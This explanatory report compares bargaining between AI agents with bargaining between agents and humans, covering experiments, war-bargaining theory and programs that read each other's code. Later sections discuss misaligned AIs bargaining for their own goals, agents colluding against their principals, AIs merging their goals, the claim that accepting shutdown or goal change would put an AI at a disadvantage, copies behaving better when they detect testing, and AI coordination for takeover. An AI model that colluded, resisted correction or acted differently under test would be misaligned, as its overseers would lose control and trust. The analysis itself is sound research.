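# Bargaining between AI agents compared with bargaining between AI agents and humans

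## What bargaining is and what is being compared

Bargaining is negotiation between parties who would all gain from some agreement but disagree over which one. For example, unions and employers bargain over wages, and governments bargain over tariffs. AI agents now do some of this bargaining. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal over several steps. In recent research it is usually a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) with instructions and tools. The retailer Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with human vendors. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, these agents close deals in days rather than the weeks or months it used to take.

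Vendors can use agents as well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes bargaining as increasingly done between language models, as both sides of a transaction delegate it. Firms therefore have money at stake in whether AI systems reach agreements more easily with one another than with people. The question also bears on the argument that AI systems would ally against humans, since an alliance is a bargain.

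### One sale

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle will take no less than $40 for it, and a buyer will pay up to $60. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $20 difference between the limits is the surplus, the total gain from reaching an agreement. At a price of $50, each side gains $10. If they reach an impasse, meaning they fail to agree, the seller keeps a bicycle worth $40 to her, the buyer keeps his money, and neither gets the $10 gain.

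*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes a similar sale, in which the seller of a house will accept no less than £50,000 and the buyer will pay no more than £70,000. If neither side lost anything by haggling, the seller could demand £69,000 forever and the buyer could insist on £51,000 forever. They have a reason to compromise only if delay hurts them. Two equally impatient people will probably split the surplus evenly, while a buyer who desperately needs a house may pay close to £69,000. So $50 is the natural price for the bicycle only if both sides are equally impatient.

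The parties usually do not know each other's limits. Economists call this private information, meaning that one side knows something the other cannot check. A seller who would accept $40 has a reason to claim she needs $55. If the buyer would pay at most $50 and believed her, he would leave, and they would miss a sale that would have made them $10 better off in total.

### Who faces whom

Bargaining can be between two humans, a human and an AI agent, or two AI agents. Cases with two AI agents may have little in common. An agent may face a copy of itself, which is called self-play. It may face a different model from the same developer, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sells to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Or it may face a model that another company built with different data and methods.

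Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations covering all three kinds of AI-with-AI match, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the state of demand. When copies of the same model negotiated under common instructions, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models of different companies negotiated with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A result from copies of one model is therefore poor evidence about AI agents in general. No people took part, so the study did not test whether any of the models would have found a human harder to bargain with.

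When an AI agent bargains with a person, the person may be the buyer or the seller, and may or may not know that the other side is a machine.

### What "easier" means

One pairing can find agreement easier than another in at least five ways. The parties may

- reach a deal more often when one is worth having,
- reach it faster,
- capture more of the surplus,
- split it more evenly,
- keep to the deal afterwards.

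The bicycle sale shows how far some of these can come apart.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $50, at once | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Sale at $50, after a delay that halves its worth to both | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Sale at $59, at once | $19 | $1 | $20 |
| Sale at $35, at once | –$5 | $25 | $20 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The sale at $35 is a quick agreement and yields the full $20, because the bicycle still goes to the person who values it more and the price only moves money between the two. The mistake shows only in the seller's column, because she has sold for $5 less than her limit. Agents can be too ready to agree in this way. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. In *The Automated but Risky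 Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over real products, each playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost and some buyers overspent their budgets, although their instructions forbade both. Buyers with ample budgets also gave in sooner than buyers with tight ones, though all were told to get the lowest price.

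A deal rate needs the qualification "when one is worth having" for the same reason. If the buyer would pay at most $35, the right outcome is no sale. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores negotiations where a deal is worthwhile separately from those where it is not. Each of 13 language models completed 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart whose hidden limit the researchers knew. Twelve of the models closed at least 93% of the worthwhile deals, and there were almost no agreements when a deal was not worthwhile. But the share of the surplus that those twelve won for their own side ranged from 52% to 69%. A crude rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer closed 99.9% of the worthwhile deals but won 39% of the surplus. The test belongs to none of the three pairings, because the counterpart was neither a person nor a language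 model, but it does show that a deal rate near 100% is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of bargaining skill.

Speed is also an ambiguous measure of how well agents bargain. Liang and Xu's agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark of two fully rational bargainers who learn from each other's offers. Under the researchers' assumptions about losses from delay, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible surplus. Yet the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and, before losses from delay were subtracted, captured more of the available surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). They seem to have used the extra rounds to find better contracts.

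That difference could arise only because the contract had more than one term. When the parties negotiate only a price, every sale between $40 and $60 yields the full $20 surplus, so measuring the surplus captured adds no information beyond the deal rate, except about losses from delay. When they must also agree on a quantity, they can sign a contract that benefits both and still miss some of the available surplus.

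Measuring how a deal is split requires a baseline. *PieArena* (2026), a study in which people negotiated against language models, measures each side's gain over what it would have had by walking away. People took 39.7% of the surplus in a scenario with stakes in dollars and 53.8% in a hiring scenario scored in points, though the margin of error for the second figure includes an even split. Which side comes out ahead can apparently change with the scenario, and an uneven split does not show that agreement was hard to reach.

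If a buyer pays for a bicycle today and the seller promises to deliver it next week, the seller would gain by keeping both the money and the bicycle. This is a commitment problem, which arises when one side would later profit from breaking its promise and nothing prevents it from doing so. It hardly matters when the buyer and seller exchange cash and bicycle on the spot. Most bargaining experiments cannot detect commitment problems because the software that runs the game carries out whatever the players agree to.

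### For whom an agent bargains

When a firm sends an agent to sell the bicycle, the firm is the agent's principal, the person or company it negotiates for. The $40 limit is the firm's, and the firm loses $5 if the agent accepts $35. The firm also chooses how patiently the agent bargains. Liang and Xu note that a firm harmed by delay can still instruct its agent to bargain as though it had unlimited time. In their experiment, the degree of patience written into the instructions accounted for 90% of the systematic variation in the split.

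Other agents, so far mostly hypothetical, would bargain for themselves. One example is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Those goals would determine the worst terms it would accept and how long it would hold out for better ones, and it would keep the gains. The debate about takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot reverse, concerns agents with goals of their own. Studies of markets and procurement concern agents that act for principals, so their evidence carries over only in part. Skill at finding terms that suit both sides might well transfer, but willingness to settle might not, because a model that agrees readily under a firm's instructions, in a game that enforces every contract, has had nothing of its own at stake and no partner who could cheat.

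The two kinds of agent can also produce the same price for different reasons, which can't be determined from the price alone. A selling agent that accepts $35 may have made a mistake, or it may have colluded with the buying agent by favouring it at the expense of its own principal. Collusion means agents cooperating with each other against the people they serve or against third parties.

People can delegate more or less of a negotiation to an AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an AI that advises a human negotiator, one that coaches them, and one that acts as their delegate. With an adviser or a coach, the AI's proposals reach the other players only through a person, so two people with AI advisers are more like two humans bargaining with help than like two agents bargaining.

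People may also treat an agent differently depending on whether it acts for a human. In an experiment with 1,198 participants, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people were markedly more generous and more inclined to return favours when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, expected a similar effect but found little evidence of one. Their 2,234 participants played in groups of three, in which any two could agree to share 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. In mixed groups, players labelled "Human" earned £0.160 more per round than those labelled "AI" when the instructions presented the AIs as autonomous, and £0.148 more when they presented them as delegates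 of a human. The data did not quite rule out a small effect of describing the AIs differently. The two experiments' results may differ because von Schenk and colleagues told participants who got the money, while the delegate description in the later experiment was about who made the decisions.

### The comparison that would answer the question

The direct test would run one game, with the same reservation prices and rules, in all three pairings, and randomly assign people to face a person or an agent. Random assignment matters because firms do not hand out work at random. Walmart gave its agents the "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases at the edge of its budget. If those deals close quickly, it may be because they were easy.

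All three pairings matter because a gap between two of them can have different causes. Suppose two people reach a worthwhile deal 80% of the time and two agents 96% of the time. If a person and an agent reach one 88% of the time, each replacement of a person by an agent adds 8 points, whoever the other party is, so agents are better at closing deals in general. If the mixed pairs manage only 75%, something goes wrong specifically between people and agents. Let HH, HA and AA be the rates for two people, mixed pairs and two agents. Then AA + HH – 2 × HA is 0 in the first case and 26 points in the second.

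A study without mixed pairs has only the 80 and the 96, which fit both explanations, so it cannot show whether agents agree more easily with each other than with people. A study without human pairs can show this, but not whether people are difficult partners for everybody or just for machines. A study without agent pairs can show only how people and machines bargain with each other.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and language models that bargained in separate groups. The study randomly assigned 216 people to groups of three to trade coloured chips that each player valued differently, then had groups of language models play from the same starting positions. In the medium-difficulty version, the people captured 59% of the greatest possible surplus and the models 62%. The models achieved this by making cautious,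 generous offers that other models usually accepted, whereas people proposed trades closer to an even split and were refused more often. Because no group included both people and models, the study can't show whether people would have accepted the models' offers as readily or held out for more.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) is the closest precedent for the full design, though it predates today's language models. The researchers built a learning algorithm called S# and compared human pairs, mixed pairs and pairs of S# in three repeated games, on an interface that hid who the partner was. They counted how often both players chose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. In the bicycle example, that outcome is a price of $50, where the product is 10 × 10 = 100, compared with 19 × 1 = 19 at $59. When players could send each other simple messages,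 human pairs and mixed pairs reached this outcome about twice as often as without them, and pairs of S# reached it more consistently than either. The researchers attributed the advantage over human pairs largely to reliability, because many people broke promises or abandoned a cooperative pattern that was working, while S# mostly did what it had announced. They estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well if they had been as loyal and honest. This is one of the few experiments that bear on whether players keep a deal, but the machine pairs were copies of a single algorithm, and the players chose moves from a short menu instead of haggling over terms.

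A person who bargains with an AI agent meets different behaviour and usually also knows that it comes from a machine. Hiding the partner's identity removes the second difference, which most studies of mixed pairs leave in. Believing that a player is an AI has an effect of its own. In the mixed groups of Godazgar and colleagues, all the behaviour was human, but players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than the others. A complete experiment would therefore independently vary what the partner is and what the person believes it to be.

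## Why AI agents might agree with each other more easily, and why they might not

In theory, two AI agents may agree more readily than an agent and a person because some obstacles to agreement may shrink when both parties are machines. The standard account of these obstacles comes from the study of war, where failure to agree is especially destructive.

### Why parties fight over what they could divide

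Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys something whoever wins, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on how to divide what they are fighting over.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 – 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 – 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from p – c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. This range is like the gap between $40 and $60 in the bicycle sale, and its width equals the two sides' combined costs. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the prize can be divided.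 Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other.

Private information can eliminate the range of divisions both sides would accept. If B knows something about its army that A doesn't, and so thinks its own chance of winning is 70%, it expects 60 from a war. A still expects 50, so no division of 100 gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting. With these costs, agreement becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%.

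B could tell A what it knows, but a weak B would make the same claim, so A has little reason to believe it. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its chances, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

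A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% of the time if B does. A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from attacking first, so it will attack unless its share is at least 65. B can expect 55 − 10 = 45 from attacking first, so it will attack unless A's share is at most 55. No split prevents both attacks, even though both sides would prefer a 60–40 division to a war. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who can't credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser is not around to retaliate.

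Replacing the war with a lottery fails for a similar reason. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, with a 60% chance for A. If A loses the draw, it has nothing but can still expect 50 from fighting, so it fights. This raises its overall chance of getting the prize to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept the lottery.

### Whether the obstacles shrink between two AIs

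An AI agent consists of files, which another party could in principle inspect, copy and run. Nobody can do this with a person. Two AIs could therefore check each other, but when an AI bargains with a human, only the human could check the other party. If only one party needs to be trusted, as when the seller of a bicycle promises to deliver it next week, an AI seller could reassure a human buyer as effectively as an AI buyer. If each party needs to trust the other, being able to check only one of them may help very little, and the benefit might appear only when both are AIs.

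Agents that can disclose private information may not want to. A seller's agent whose instructions set a $40 minimum would be foolish to show them to a buyer who might otherwise pay $55. The Japanese dilemma would also persist, because if an AI proved it could break into a rival's computers by showing how, the rival could use that information to fix the weakness. Agents could perhaps prove some facts while hiding others, but only if their designs allowed this.

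Two AIs may also disagree less about the odds. Fearon argues that parties should reach different estimates only if they have different information or reason imperfectly. Two models trained on much the same text might make similar estimates, or similar mistakes, while a person and a model could differ more.

People and firms rely on courts and reputations to make their commitments credible, and an AI agent may or may not have access to either. In the experiment by Crandall and colleagues, the algorithm S# did well largely because it kept its word, but its partners had to learn this from experience. A partner who could read the algorithm beforehand, and be sure that the same algorithm would run, would not need that experience.

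### Programs that read each other

Open-source game theory is the study of players who can read each other's code. Its usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives a player's own payoff, using the traditional numbers.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

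A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Both would sign a binding agreement to cooperate if they could.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs that choose for them. One such program, now usually called CliqueBot, works as follows:

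1. It receives the source code of the other player's program.
2. It compares that code with its own.
3. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they are not.

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so this pair of programs is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The game is played only once, and no court or reputation enforces cooperation.

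However, CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the first copy behaves. Two companies would have to agree on the same text in advance, down to the last character.

Later programs can cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, because they check what the partner will do instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that do this with mathematical proofs. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects.

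Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains why. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of S existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The proof system can therefore prove, from the programs' code, that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this can also prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof of S and cooperate. A real program can search only through proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a computer to check the mathematics of such limited programs.

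Programs can also simulate each other to predict what the other will do, but if both always do this, the simulations never end because each one starts another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a remedy in which the program has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations takes about 20 steps on average to reach a program that simply cooperates, and every other program in the chain then copies it. A partner that always defects gains little, since it gets 5 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for a partner that cooperates. With three players, the number of simulations can grow quickly because each one starts almost two more on average.

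These results show that cooperation is possible between programs that can read each other, but it isn't inevitable, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Even experts find it hard to predict what such programs will do when they meet. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives examples of designs that look certain to defect against each other but cooperate, and of others that look certain to cooperate but defect.

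A person could submit CliqueBot too, because the benefit comes from handing the decision to code that the partner can read and the player cannot override. AI agents have an advantage here only to the extent that they are such code, or can write it more easily than people can.

Agents would often know only part of each other's code. They might be able to ask each other questions, or know only that they belong to the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with small programs, not neural networks, playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program had only a probability estimate of which program it was facing. More accurate estimates made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and more of that cooperation survived when successful programs spread at the expense of others.

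### Language models as authors and readers

The 2013 tournament that first let people enter arbitrary programs showed how hard it is to analyse a rival's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models have since made reading code much easier.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they had also scrambled every other name. So the models were not just relying on names and comments. They did worse on programs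 that acted partly at random.

The researchers then had copies of the AI model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, every agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. All three types generally scored best against the second, cooperative type, but they exploited it only moderately. The programs themselves read their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

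This makes the experiment weak evidence for the value of reading code. Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without reading code, by punishing defection in later rounds. The outcome also depended on the game. When the researchers simulated successful types replacing unsuccessful ones, both cooperative and deceptive types could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, where players lost points when the other player took their coins, the pure score-maximizers displaced all other types.

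Glass replaced code with plain language, using nine short documents that each described a strategy for deciding whether to share a sum equally with another player or keep all of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy implied. The strategy that shared only with those who would share with it came first, and the one that always kept everything came last. The game favored cooperation, though, because one share received made up for about five shares given.

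The results also show that parties can fully understand each other and still not cooperate. One strategy was not to share with players who were generous to everybody, on the grounds that they support exploiters. Another was not to share with anyone who would take from such players. Players using these two strategies could read each other's rules, but each took everything when it had the chance.

None of this implies that AI agents cooperate by default. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games in every combination. With no means of commitment, they achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperating, and all the newer models defected almost every time. The researchers then changed the rules in several ways:

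| Change to the game | Share of the cooperative gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see their partners' past behaviour but keep changing partners | 23–32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Players can agree to binding payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

The models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, and the software enforced the winning proposal. This enforcement seems to matter far more than both parties being AIs. No humans took part, so the study cannot show whether people would have gained as much from the same contracts, with each other or with the models.

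### Merging instead of promising

The computer engineer Wei Dai has proposed a more radical way for AIs to solve commitment problems. Suppose each AI has a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome by how well it serves the AI's goals. Two AIs could combine their formulas into a compromise, then either adopt it themselves or build a successor that pursues it and give that successor their resources. In the dispute over the prize, A and B might build a successor that devotes 60 units to A's goal and 40 to B's. This would save the 20 units they would lose in a war. After the handover, there would be no separate A or B left to break the deal.

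People cannot do this with each other or with an AI, so the proposal would give an advantage only to pairs of AIs. The nearest human equivalents are perhaps raising children together and marriages between ruling families, but parents usually keep control of their resources for as long as they can, and their children may want something else.

Wei Dai concludes from the proposal that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on sharing the protection of such laws. Wei Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the merged system would have to either allow this or not. Such safety measures might therefore put an AI at a disadvantage against AIs without them.

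The main objection is that today's systems may have no explicit goals to merge. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network behaves as intended. No separate part of the network has to contain a list of goals. If it pursues a goal at all, that goal may be spread across weights that also do everything else.

Wei Dai and others have answered that merging doesn't require a neat formula. Two networks could each score the available options, and the merged system could choose the one with the highest combined score. Or the AIs could negotiate what a successor should value and train it together. He also expects AIs with separable goals to outcompete those without, because they could merge.

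But the scores being added have no common unit. An AI could multiply all its scores by ten without changing its preferences, and it would get ten times the weight in the total. The two AIs would therefore have to negotiate the weights, which would reopen the original dispute over the split. Each would also need to know that the other had reported its scores truthfully and that the successor would do what they had agreed. If one handed over its resources first, it would depend on the other to do the same. So merging could remove the temptation to break a deal later, but only for AIs that could already judge fairly well what the other wanted and intended to do.

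### Cooperating with a likely copy

Agents that can't read each other may still know that they are alike. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will often make the same choice, which might give each a reason to cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's, and p is the probability that both choose alike. If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability p and defects otherwise, so the agent expects 3 × p + 0 × (1 – p) = 3p. If it defects, the other defects with probability p and cooperates otherwise, so it expects 1 × p + 5 × (1 – p) = 5 – 4p. Cooperating is better when 3p is more than 5 – 4p, which means p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. The expected payoffs are 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting when p is 90%, and 1.8 and 2.6 when p is 60%.

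Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that one player's decision may be evidence of what the other will do, but can't change it, because the players choose separately. If the other player cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent itself decides, then cooperating yields 3q and defecting yields 5q + (1 – q) = 1 + 4q, which is higher for every value of q. On this view, an agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself.

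Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that two copies who follow it get 3 each, while two copies who follow causal reasoning get 1 each. Causal theorists can accept this and still say that each cooperating copy would have got 5 by defecting. The two sides disagree about whether it makes sense to imagine one copy deciding differently while the other stays the same.

Language models also differ on whether being similar to a partner is a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, typically because it treated its partner as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence.

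The models also had to decide what a similarity score meant. They most often assumed that a partner who didn't match their choice would defect. Defecting then always yields 1, while cooperating yields 3p on average, where p is the similarity score, so the threshold for cooperating falls from 71% to 33%. Two agents who agree that they are 50% similar could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to cooperate if they interpret the score differently.

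The same threshold can arise, without the philosophical dispute, when an agent's partner reads its program. Suppose the partner predicts correctly with probability r whether the program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it predicts cooperation. A program that cooperates then earns 3r on average and one that defects earns 5 – 4r, so cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). A causal decision theorist can accept this, because the choice of program affects what the partner does. The 88% accuracy in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test is above the threshold, but nobody had written those programs to mislead the models reading them.

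### The sceptical case

Most of the arguments so far assume that an AI can learn something reliable about how another AI will decide. In an online debate about AI coordination, one sceptic compared AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Even with a neural network's weights, researchers can't yet reliably work out a model's intentions, and an AI would face the same difficulty. CliqueBot works without such understanding, but only between exact copies.

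An AI could instead run a copy of its partner in a simulated situation and observe what it does. But the copy may realize it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise, a problem people already face when they test AI systems. The AI would also need to know that the copy was the same system it would deal with, because a partner with an incentive to deceive could supply a trustworthy copy and run something else.

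Another objection to the argument from similarity is that humans have very similar brains and origins, yet they fight wars. A defender of the argument asked what would happen if billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann worked around the world and came to think that they should be in charge. The sceptic replied that the copies would probably not decide anything together, because cooperating even with a near-copy is difficult, and that most would end up working for the people who had created them or worked closely with them. A copy that has spent months on different work for a different employer has different information and may have different loyalties. Experiments are needed to find out how similar real models are and whether similarity helps them agree.

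AIs might find coordination harder than people do. A person has only one body and so can't easily disappear after breaking an agreement, but software that can copy itself to another computer may be much harder to find and punish. AIs could also have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans, which would make an unfamiliar AI harder to predict than an unfamiliar person.

Those who expect AIs to coordinate well mostly reply that these are limits of present systems. They expect AIs much more intelligent than humans to see what they could gain by cooperating, and to work out how to read each other or build systems that can be read. Designers and competition might also favour AIs that cooperate well. But competition can equally favour AIs that benefit from others' cooperation without contributing, unless the others can detect and exclude them. Some people expect the ability to coordinate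 to grow gradually, so that AIs would be only somewhat better at it than people when they first gained substantial power. Others doubt that coordination matters so much for AI takeover, because the Spanish conquistadors fought each other while conquering the Americas.

Even AIs that could read each other perfectly and make unbreakable promises would have to agree on a split. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to what they would get otherwise. In the bicycle sale, that includes every price from $41 to $59, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

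Better means of commitment can make this problem worse. Suppose the seller submits a program that accepts nothing below $55, and the buyer submits one that pays no more than $45. Both programs are readable and binding, so no deal is possible. If the seller can commit first and show the program to the buyer, the buyer's best response is to pay $55, so each side has a reason to commit early and ask for a lot. When both do so at once, they lose the whole $20 surplus, whereas people who are bad at keeping to their threats can still back down.

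Two copies that treat their own demands as evidence of each other's might avoid this. Each would expect that if it demanded $15 of the surplus, the other would too, so it would ask for $10 instead. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent normally have different instructions, limits and deadlines. If one is under more pressure to close the deal, neither can decide what to ask for just by assuming the other will ask for the same amount.

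## People and language models playing the same bargaining games

Researchers can compare AI agents with people by having all-human groups and all-AI groups play the same bargaining game. In such experiments, language models have mostly agreed smoothly with each other, apparently because they concede a lot. It is harder to tell whether they would agree as smoothly with people.

### Trading coloured chips

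The chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues gave to 216 people and to groups of language models works as follows:

1. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. There are two, three or four colours, depending on the version.
2. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00.
3. Players take turns to offer some chips of one colour for some of another, until each has made three offers.
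4. The other two players decide separately whether to accept. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade.

The players can see everyone's chips and all past offers, but they can't talk. Each human participant received $4 plus the amount their chips gained in value in one of their two games.

Suppose Ann and Ben both value green chips at $0.50, but Ann values red chips at $0.80 and Ben values them at $0.30. If Ann offers five green chips for five red ones, she gives up $2.50 and receives $4.00, a gain of $1.50, while Ben gains $1.00. If she offers seven green chips for the five red ones, she gains $0.50 and Ben gains $2.00. The total gain is $2.50 either way, because the same five red chips go to the person who values them more. But if Ben values red chips at $0.60, he would lose $0.50 on the even swap and should refuse it, whereas he would still gain $0.50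 from the offer of seven green chips. Generous offers therefore succeed in more cases but leave the proposer a smaller gain.

Every group contained only one kind of player. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions from May 2024. The researchers told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that lost them money. They also wrote Bayesian agents, which are programs specialised for the game that estimate the other players' private values and revise the estimates after every answer.

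The researchers calculated the greatest total gain the players could have made, without leaving anyone worse off, if they had known each other's values. The table shows how much of that gain the groups achieved on average.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

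Chance could easily explain the differences between people and GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly worse than people in the games with three and four colours, so a group of identical AI agents isn't necessarily efficient.

### Similar totals from different trades

People and GPT-4o made quite different offers. These are the averages for the three-colour game:

| Players | Proposer's gain if accepted: accepted offers | Proposer's gain if accepted: refused offers | Chips offered per chip requested: accepted offers | Chips offered per chip requested: refused offers |
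|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

People tended to propose even swaps, and afterwards many described fairness or mutual benefit as part of their strategy. In its accepted offers, GPT-4o gave away almost two chips for each one it received, and it gained about a third as much as a human proposer. Its smaller gains did not lower the group's total, because what a proposer gives up goes to the other player. GPT-4o groups also accepted a larger share of offers than human groups did.

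Some of this generosity may have been miscalculation. The screen showed people what their own proposals would earn them, while the models had to calculate this. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost about $0.30 on average on each of its accepted proposals, contrary to its instructions.

Conceding early could also mean missing a better trade later. Qian and colleagues give the example of a player who gains $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. The player then can't accept a $2.00 trade offered on the next turn, because they have too few red chips left. GPT-4o often got into this position because it committed its chips before better offers came along.

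The Bayesian agents gained the most even though the other agents refused many of their offers. Each Bayesian agent proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming that the others would accept anything that earned them money. A refusal used up a turn but gave the agent information that helped it make a better offer later. For example, if both of the others refuse to give seven blue chips for five green ones worth $2.50, each must value a blue chip at about $0.36 or more, because at any lower value the trade would have earned them money.

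The Bayesian agents' assumption is true of each other but probably not of people, who sometimes turn down a profitable offer because it seems unfair. An agent would mistake such a refusal for evidence of a high private value and base its next offer on that wrong estimate. These agents may therefore be better partners for each other than for people. This would be because the researchers programmed them to accept exactly the offers they expect others to accept, and language models are not guaranteed to do the same.

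### Newer models in the chip game

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now more than two years old. Qian and colleagues also tested two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which did not make large concessions. About 90% of their offers traded one chip for one chip, and their groups gained less than the human groups.

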